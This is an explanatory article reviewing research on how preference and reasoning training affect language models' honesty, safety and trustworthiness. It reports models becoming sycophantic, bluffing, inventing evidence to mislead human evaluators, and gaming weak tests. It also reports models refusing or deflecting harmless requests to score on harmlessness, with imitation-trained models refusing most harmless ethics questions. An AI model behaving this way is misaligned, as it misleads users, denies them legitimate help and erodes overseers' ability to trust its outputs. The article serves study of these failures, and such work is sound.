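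Rafailov and colleagues then rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

−log σ(β log [π(*y*_w|*x*)/π_SFT(*y*_w|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*_l|*x*)/π_SFT(*y*_l|*x*)]).

Training on this loss is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each update makes the winning answer more probable and the losing one less so, and the change is larger for pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO became common among developers of open models partly because it is much simpler to run than PPO. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) applied it to models of up to 70 billion parameters. General capabilities hardly changed, but answers became longer and scores on a multilingual test fell significantly.

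### A tax at OpenAI and a bonus at Anthropic

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3. When a task required using only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But plain RLHF also made the model worse at several standard tasks. Ouyang and colleagues responded by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement step. This adds a term γ log π(*x*) to the objective, which keeps rewarding the model for predicting such text. The table shows scores for the largest models. "With examples" means the prompt included some solved cases.

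| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
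| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

The remedy removed most of the performance loss when the prompt included examples, but most of the loss on DROP remained when it did not. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the lost scores on the smallest model, even with β at 100 times its default.

The remedy also reversed part of the gain in truthfulness. The loss was modest for the largest model, but for the 1.3-billion-parameter model the share of true and informative answers fell from 52.4% to 28.5%, not far above the 19.3% of a GPT-3 model of the same size. This makes sense if models pick up popular myths from pretraining text. These scores come from automatic graders, and Ouyang and colleagues put the overall improvement more cautiously, at about twice as many true and informative answers as GPT-3.

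InstructGPT also became more obedient to harmful requests. When a prompt asked for biased output, its average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The contractors who ranked answers for training had put helpfulness to the user first, so a reward model trained on their rankings should have favored roughly this behavior.

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF also made their small models worse at programming and their large ones better, although the comparisons used for training contained very little code. The improvement was modest. A good prompt helped the original programming model slightly more than RLHF did, which fits the idea that RLHF draws out existing ability. They also give a reason to doubt that size itself caused the small models' decline. Nearly all the comparisons were between answers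 written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were trained with feedback on answers quite unlike their own.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's model lost abilities even at 175 billion parameters. When its RLHF training didn't include pretraining text, it got worse at HellaSwag, a test on which Anthropic's larger models improved. The two companies also used different data and procedures. Bai and colleagues didn't test translation or SQuAD-style reading comprehension, where Ouyang and colleagues found some of the biggest losses, so Anthropic's conclusion that RLHF barely reduces large models' abilities applies only to the abilities it measured.

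"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. One group of crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. Another group tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the worse one. A reward model trained on only one of these sets did worse than chance on the other. Early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because refusing or deflecting was an easy way to score well on harmlessness. The comparisons taught the assistants what to avoid but included few examples of excellent replies to harmful requests.

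Capability helped reward models balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Multiplying the weight on harmlessness by ten reduced the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the largest one's by only 1.5%. A larger reward model is probably better at telling which requests are harmful, so it has to trade one goal against the other less often.

### Five kinds of trust, before and after

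In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Aaron Li, Satyapriya Krishna and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University tested how training on Anthropic's comparisons affects trustworthiness more broadly. They fine-tuned three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B on the winning answers from about 100,000 comparisons (SFT). They then trained each fine-tuned model further with PPO and, separately, with DPO. They tested the models before SFT, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO.

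| Aspect | Test | Change over the whole procedure | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 983 morally wrong actions: is this wrong? | Missed wrongs fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Stereotypes | 1,152 biased statements: do you agree? | Agreement rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 | SFT |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA with four or five options | Accuracy fell by 25% | SFT |
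| Privacy | 1,800 requests for information given in confidence | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Completing sentences that invite abuse | Almost none | SFT raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |

The 25% and 12% figures for truthfulness and privacy are presumably relative changes, not percentage points. Li and colleagues describe the improvement in ethics as 31%, which is the fall of about 17.5 points divided by the starting value of 56.8. If the truthfulness figure is calculated the same way, a 25% fall in accuracy would take a model from 40% to 30%, not to 15%.

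The toxicity results show how the training stages can work against each other. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the winning answers in the data as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the losing ones. SFT makes the model more toxic because it imitates all the winning answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO reduce toxicity because they learn from the contrast between winning and losing answers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

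In one privacy test, for example, the user listed several people's phone numbers, told the model to keep them private, and then asked for one. Li and colleagues think that comparisons based on helpfulness teach a model to comply with the latest request without teaching it why privacy matters. They similarly attribute the rise in agreement with stereotypes to sycophancy.

### How much of this was a habit of saying yes?

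The ethics and stereotype questions both ended with a cue to choose "Yes" or "No". All 983 actions in the ethics questions were wrong, so a model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score on ethics and the worst possible score on stereotypes. The share of "Yes" answers rose by about 17 points on ethics and by more than 40 on stereotypes, so a general drift towards "Yes" could account for the entire gain in ethics. By the end, the models agreed with stereotypes more often than they recognised a wrong action as wrong. ETHICS also includes acceptable actions, and asking about those would have shown whether the models could distinguish them from wrong ones.

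The low temperature used in these tests probably magnified the drift. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.01 to capture each model's most representative behaviour, so the models nearly always gave their most probable answer. At that setting, a model that favours "No" by 51 to 49 almost always rejects a stereotype, and a two-point shift makes it almost always agree. The choice is reasonable, but it means that a jump from below 0.4 to above 0.8 needn't reflect an equally big change in the underlying probabilities.

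This objection doesn't apply to the results on truthfulness and privacy, which didn't use yes-or-no questions. But on privacy, a weak model can avoid leaking a phone number just by failing to answer the question, so part of the increase in leaks may come from the models getting better at following instructions.

Another experiment, *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues, 2025), applied DPO and two related methods to Llama 3 8B and measured bias against African Americans. It tested explicit bias directly and covert bias by matched-guise probing, which compares a model's reactions to the same content in different dialects. According to the workshop version, RLHF in most cases made both kinds worse or left them about the same. The claim that general feedback training doesn't remove bias from pretraining is therefore fairly safe, and safer than the claim that it makes bias two and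 a half times as bad.

### Small models or old data?

Li and colleagues expected similar effects in models above 7 billion parameters, because earlier research had found that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy. But that research compared finished models, so it can't show how a given training step affects a large one.

Using comparisons from the same collection, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF instead improved their large models' scores on TruthfulQA, with bigger gains for bigger models. They warned against extrapolating alignment results from small models to large ones. However, they didn't fine-tune on the winning answers first, the step that caused most of the drop in truthfulness in Li and colleagues' experiment. The difference in results could be due to model size, the extra step, or both. Comparing Li and colleagues' models with each other can't separate these explanations,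 because the two largest were fine-tuned on the winning answers with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 50 times lower than the smallest model's.

Newer data can reverse the result even in a small model. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 45.2 on TruthfulQA. The model scored between 46.4 and 55.7 after SFT on three recent instruction datasets, and between 56.3 and 62.5 after DPO. DPO also improved its reasoning and especially its ability to follow instructions. Some of the TruthfulQA gain could come from superficial changes, such as a greater readiness to say "No", and Llama-3.1-8B is a better starting model than Pythia. Still, this is good evidence for the same-step claim at nearly the size where Li and colleagues found harm. Their results seem to reflect one collection of comparisons from 2022, and how they used it, more than feedback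 training in general.

### Tracing a change to its training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which comparisons were responsible. Their method estimates how much a model's loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The basic formula is

influence = −*g*_testᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_train,

where each *g* is a gradient, showing how the loss on that example responds to small changes in the weights, and *H* is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries. The researchers therefore used an approximation, applied to a low-rank version of the changes that training had made. They averaged the results into a contribution score between −1 and 1. A higher score means that more of the training examples pushed in the direction of the observed change.

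The scores partly match the experiments. In the two largest models, SFT's highest score was for stereotypes (0.064 for Pythia and 0.115 for Llama). For privacy, PPO and DPO scored between 0.060 and 0.124, while SFT scored about 0.04. The match is weaker for truthfulness, where SFT did most of the harm but scored only 0.021 for Pythia. Li and colleagues say that a low average usually means a few examples caused most of the change.

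They also picked out comparisons that looked harmful, and the estimates mostly agreed. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the winning answer starts by saying that some stereotypes are well-founded. In another, the winning answer to a question about identity theft recommends malware. These examples show how fine-tuning on winning answers could go wrong.

The estimates are rough, though. Li and colleagues justify the approximation by saying that the losses are convex, meaning they have a single valley, but a neural network's loss isn't convex as a function of its weights. More importantly, they didn't delete the suspect examples and train again. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) did this with a newer training dataset. After training on the filtered version, attacks succeeded less often against models with up to 8 billion parameters, and capability was comparable. Deleting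 examples at random didn't have the same effect. For the smallest Qwen 3 model tested, it raised the success rate of one type of attack from 47.7% to 52.0%.

### Feedback training in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since changed both who gives the feedback and what it rewards. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an already aligned model compares the answers using written principles. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that this saves human labour and addresses the tendency of RLHF models to become harmless but evasive, since the principles can include helpfulness as well. People still decide what counts as good behaviour, but by writing principles instead of judging thousands of pairs of answers.

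Some developers also write rewards specifically for safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which another model grades each answer from 1 to 5. For harmful requests, the reward depends on how little harmful help the model gives, with three quarters of the weight on the final answer and a quarter on any visible reasoning. For harmless ones, it depends on how helpful the answer is, and a refusal gets no reward. The model therefore can't score well by refusing everything, a shortcut that Anthropic's early assistants had tended toward.

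In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that adding this after DPO improved mathematics and instruction following in the 8-billion-parameter model, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. At 70 billion parameters, the safety average fell from 89.0 to 88.3. Both models still scored well above Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models of the same sizes, which averaged 75.2 and 76.5.

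*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards, and reports consistent gains from all three stages for the versions trained to reason. Safety improved less steadily. Latif and colleagues tested the ordinary 7-billion-parameter assistant on two sets of harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% before any of these stages to 3.0% after SFT. DPO then raised it, and the finished model was at 3.9%. On AILuminate, the share fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT but ended at 9.8%.

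SFT produced nearly all of the improvement in safety here, although it was the most damaging stage for stereotypes and truthfulness in the Harvard experiment. The two results are compatible because SFT teaches imitation, and the two projects gave their models very different answers to imitate. The later stages undid part of the improvement, but the finished assistant was still far safer than the model it started from.

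Feedback that improves some of a model's abilities doesn't seem to improve others. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) followed OLMo 3 through the same stages and measured how well it distinguished sound sources from flawed ones. Its sensitivity to incoherent research methods was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO and 0.61 after two rounds of verifiable rewards, while its sensitivity to fabricated statistics was 0.02 after SFT and only 0.06 at the end.

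## Why can training for human approval make a model less honest?

Li and colleagues blamed sycophancy for their models' growing agreement with stereotypes but didn't test that explanation. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. RLHF could plausibly encourage it, because people can't always tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, and when they can't, they reward both equally.

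### When bluffing pays

Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. It can invent a confident answer or say "I'm not sure". Raters give the invented answer 0.9 if they miss the error and 0.1 if they catch it, and they give the honest reply 0.6. If they catch a share *c* of errors, bluffing earns on average

0.9(1 − *c*) + 0.1*c* = 0.9 − 0.8*c*.

This is more than 0.6 whenever *c* is below 0.375, so training favours bluffing unless raters catch at least 37.5% of errors. The numbers are made up, but their order is realistic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

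Usually the model has some chance *p* of being right. Suppose raters give a confident answer 0.9 if it is right or if they miss its error, and 0.1 if they catch the error, while "I'm not sure" gets 0.6. If raters catch errors with probability *c*, a confident answer earns 0.9 − 0.8*c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than "I'm not sure" earns whenever *c* is below 0.375/(1 − *p*).

| Situation | Chance of being right | Errors caught | Threshold | A confident answer earns | Training favours |
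|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate question, ordinary raters | 50% | 80% | 75% | 0.58 | "I'm not sure" |
| Hard question, ordinary raters | 20% | 30% | 47% | 0.71 | Bluffing |
| Hard question, better raters | 20% | 60% | 47% | 0.52 | "I'm not sure" |

A harder question has two opposite effects. The model is right less often, which lowers the threshold, the share of errors raters must catch before bluffing scores worse than admitting doubt. But raters also miss more errors, and in this example that effect is larger. Raters can also lower the threshold by giving more credit for honest doubt. For a model with no chance of being right, raising the reward for "I'm not sure" from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the threshold from 37.5% to 12.5%.

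### What raters actually reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also often went along with a user who attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. They could name the right poet when asked, so this was a failure of disposition rather than knowledge.

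To see whether feedback was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 label 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparisons. They then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

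They also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above both, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

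*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of comparisons and found a weaker preference for agreement. The answers raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, so much of it was reasonable.

### How training amplifies a small tilt

Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect, because ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*r*/β). Suppose a user states a false belief, and agreeing earns 0.1 more reward than correcting it. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, or about 2.7. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 73% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would agree less than 3% of the time. But if β is 0.02, the factor is 148, and the two models would agree 99% and 60% of the time.

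In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that weak training pressure increases sycophancy if agreeing answers receive higher rewards than corrections on average. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase it. Their analysis also suggests that capability could help, because a model with high confidence in the correct answer rarely agrees with a false belief before this training. Training then has little sycophancy to amplify unless the pressure is strong.

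The researchers checked this by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, which generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues had found that some kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while others fell when they used best-of-*N*.

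Sycophancy tests can also mislead developers. Many count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this count depends on both how far the objection moves the model and how firmly the model held its first answer, and that training after pretraining mostly changes how firmly it held that answer. The count can therefore rise without the model becoming more sycophantic.

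### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model adds its own errors to those of the raters, and training can exploit both. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of the reward model's errors. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

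The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-*N*, the large model's score followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of optimisation and the second is the damage. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, quality would peak at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would make the result about a third worse. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

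Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference, and quality peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for DPO, even though DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

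Better reward models can fix only part of the problem. In this experiment, the large model's judgments were correct by definition, but real raters make mistakes. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would reproduce those mistakes, and a language model trained on it could still learn to bluff.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. The evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

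| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on this kind of task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely changed. On the stories, the share of errors that evaluators caught fell from more than half to about a third. With the rewards in the bluffing example, that drop would take the detection rate from above the 37.5% threshold to below it. The trained models became better at inventing evidence and at keeping a false argument consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

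Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task never received the story. The language model received only a small part of it, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't reward correctness, training could only make the model more persuasive. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check everything either.

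When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model. With the stories cut short again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as its reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

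The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF normally does, but both teams' results show that the outcome depends heavily on what the grader knows. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, models trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. A model became more persuasive when it was rewarded for arguments that nobody could check, and more accurate when both it and the grader were given the relevant facts.

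### Warm models and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training a model to write in a style people like can also make it sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed emotion.

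The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. When two models were trained on cold versions of the same replies, their error rates changed by between a 13-point fall and a 3-point rise, so fine-tuning in general didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. The training was supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show that RLHF makes models warm. But if raters favour warmth, training for their approval could produce more false answers even if nobody preferred a falsehood.

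In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Users who enjoy compliments have little reason to give them low ratings. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes a lapse in behaviour to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the laboratory evidence, but accept that training on approval has led deployed systems to mislead people. They stress that this came from optimising for users' reactions, which differ from the judgments of paid annotators.

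### Tests that reward guessing

Automatic tests can also encourage bluffing if they give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods. Some errors start in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out. Not knowing a birthday is a failure of competence, but the model could still say that it doesn't know.

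Most tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". In one review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for that answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so this scoring can shape a model even if they never train it on the tests.

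OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model has higher accuracy, but the newer one would score higher if each wrong answer carried a penalty of just 0.05 points. Few people who rely on the answers would think an error deserves a smaller penalty.

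Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model about the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right expects

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This rewards calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence that matches how often the model is right.

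In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and right answers, so a developer who adopted it would fall in an accuracy ranking. Such an alignment tax comes from the scoring, since the model knows as much as before. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the GPT-5 model that had often declined became more accurate than o4-mini.

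### Is human feedback the problem, or poor feedback?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the problem is inherent in asking people which of two answers is better, because agreement with the rater tends to go along with apparent quality. A single choice can't separate the two, and more choices of the same kind won't help. The last point is probably right, since a thousand raters who share a misconception are no better than ten. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also ranks the answers.

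But developers can change what raters know and what they are asked to reward. Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and best-of-*N* sampling then produced less sycophancy than with the unmodified reward model. A hypothetical reward model that always favoured the truth did much better still, leaving about 25% of answers sycophantic on the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 75% for the real one. Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when a model endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, and they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced it. Detecting agreement reliably is difficult, however, since a model could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

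AI-assisted grading has less direct evidence behind it. Other models can write critiques, generate tests for a program, break a task into smaller parts or debate each other in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tried these methods on subtle errors that are likely to mislead people, which are the errors raters need help catching.

Recent models seem better at admitting ignorance. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species and allowed them to answer "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, and the full-sized GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names. The small GPT-5-nano did best, which suggests that declining to answer depends more on training than on size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language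 Models* describes a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training made sycophancy worse, but greater scale and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. These comparisons don't show which change in training was responsible, so they can't establish that better feedback was the cause.

On balance, the evidence suggests that poor feedback, more than human feedback as such, makes models less honest. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrective answers higher on most prompts, and optimising against them on those prompts made models more honest. But the quality of feedback depends on the task. Someone who can easily spot a wrong capital city may miss a fabricated argument about a long story after reading for three minutes. As models take on harder work, the same raters will catch fewer errors, so the same training method can start to reward bluffing.

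## Does training models to reason cost them their good behaviour?

Human raters often miss errors in answers to hard problems, so programs that check answers seem like a better source of feedback. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on such programs to train reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models are much better at mathematics and programming than earlier ones. But a program that checks answers doesn't measure anything else about the model, including whether it still refuses to help with a crime.

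### Three ways to build a reasoning model

Developers often start from an instruction-tuned model and use one or more of these methods:

1. Imitation: they fine-tune the model on worked solutions with every step written out.
2. Reinforcement learning on checked answers: the model attempts problems, and a program rewards it for correct results.
3. Distillation: a stronger reasoning model writes the solutions, and a smaller model learns to reproduce them.

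Distillation also trains models by imitation, but usually with many more examples. The s1.1 models learned from about 1,000 worked solutions, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 800,000 examples to train small models on the output of its reasoning model R1.

A checking program can be very simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that finds the final answer in the model's output and compares it with the known one. A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, gets the score

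*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

None of these methods protects earlier safety training by default. A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its mathematics. If a change to the weights improves its proofs but weakens its refusals, training will keep the change because the objective doesn't measure refusals. A penalty for drifting from the original model gives limited protection, since developers normally compute it on the training problems, few of which are requests the model should refuse. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage of training R1.

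### Six kinds of trust, before and after

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models of similar size. The tests covered safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and how models handle questions about events after their training. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, but the safety score fell from 80% to 20%, accuracy on ETHICS fell from 59.1% to 25.7%, and the privacy score fell from 77.6% to 17.3%.

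No single group of models showed all these changes. The MATH500 average covers three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one for each method. The safety result comes from distilled models, the stereotyping result from models trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four from models trained by imitation. The imitation model scored 42.4% on MATH500, lower than the model it started from. So most of the losses in the headline comparison come from a method that didn't improve mathematics at the one size tested.

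The table separates the methods. All figures are percentages, and the baseline column averages five instruction-tuned models.

| Measure | Baseline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (1.5B models only) | 49.8 | 42.4 | 87.2 | 82.8 |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, instructions forbid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
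| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| ETHICS accuracy, short scenarios | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| ETHICS questions refused | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

Imitation did by far the most damage. Distillation barely changed toxicity and made leaks much rarer, but distilled models refused many harmless ethics questions.

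The pairs are less well matched than they look. DeepSeek built the four distilled models from pretrained versions of Qwen and Llama, which had never had the baselines' instruction tuning. These versions had little safety training to lose, so the distilled models' low safety score can't show that learning to reason destroyed it. DeepScaleR, the smallest model in the reinforcement learning group, started as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. With neutral instructions, its toxicity score was 23.6, compared with 23.3 for the distilled model and 11.9 for the instruction-tuned baseline, so reinforcement learning itself seems to have added almost nothing to the score.

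DeepScaleR also accounts for nearly all of the increase in stereotyping that Kini and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning. Under neutral instructions, it gave stereotyped answers 43% of the time, compared with 39% for the distilled model it came from. Every model with more than 1.5 billion parameters did so 2% of the time or less, with or without reasoning training. Some larger reasoning models, however, became more biased when the instructions encouraged offensive answers.

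### Worse judgments or more refusals?

As ethics accuracy fell after imitation training, refusals rose from 0.52% to 82.73%. The scoring appears to ignore refused questions. The smallest imitation model refused all 1,000 short scenarios and has no accuracy score, so the average accuracy of 25.7% covers only the other two. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 277 questions and got about 54 right, and the 14-billion-parameter model answered 241 and got about 77 right.

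These models had become nearly useless for judging everyday moral questions, but their morals had not necessarily become worse. The few questions they did answer may be unusual. The test has problems even without refusals. Before any reasoning training, Llama 3.1 8B got only 26.4% right, while guessing should get about half right.

A similar problem affects the questions about news events. The imitation models scored zero because the test required the exact answer and nothing else. When answers containing the right words also counted, the 7-billion-parameter model got 6.2% right on questions from 2023, still below its baseline's 14.7%.

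The toxicity and privacy results are harder to dismiss. The imitation models did start from the instruction-tuned models they were compared with, and toxicity under neutral instructions rose at all three model sizes. After the imitation training, even explicit instructions to avoid toxic language made little difference. In one privacy test, the prompt included three examples of refusing to reveal personal data. The 7-billion-parameter baseline still leaked data 9.9% of the time and the imitation model 84.7% of the time, which a general habit of refusing can't explain.

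### What drift from the original model can show

Kini and colleagues suggest that these losses come from a broad shift in behaviour, which they measured with the KL divergence between each reasoning model and its baseline. On the ethics questions, the divergence was 410 for the imitation model, 27 for the distilled one and 19 for DeepScaleR. On the toxicity prompts, it was 474, 357 and 346. The imitation model, which diverged most on both sets, was also the most toxic of the three.

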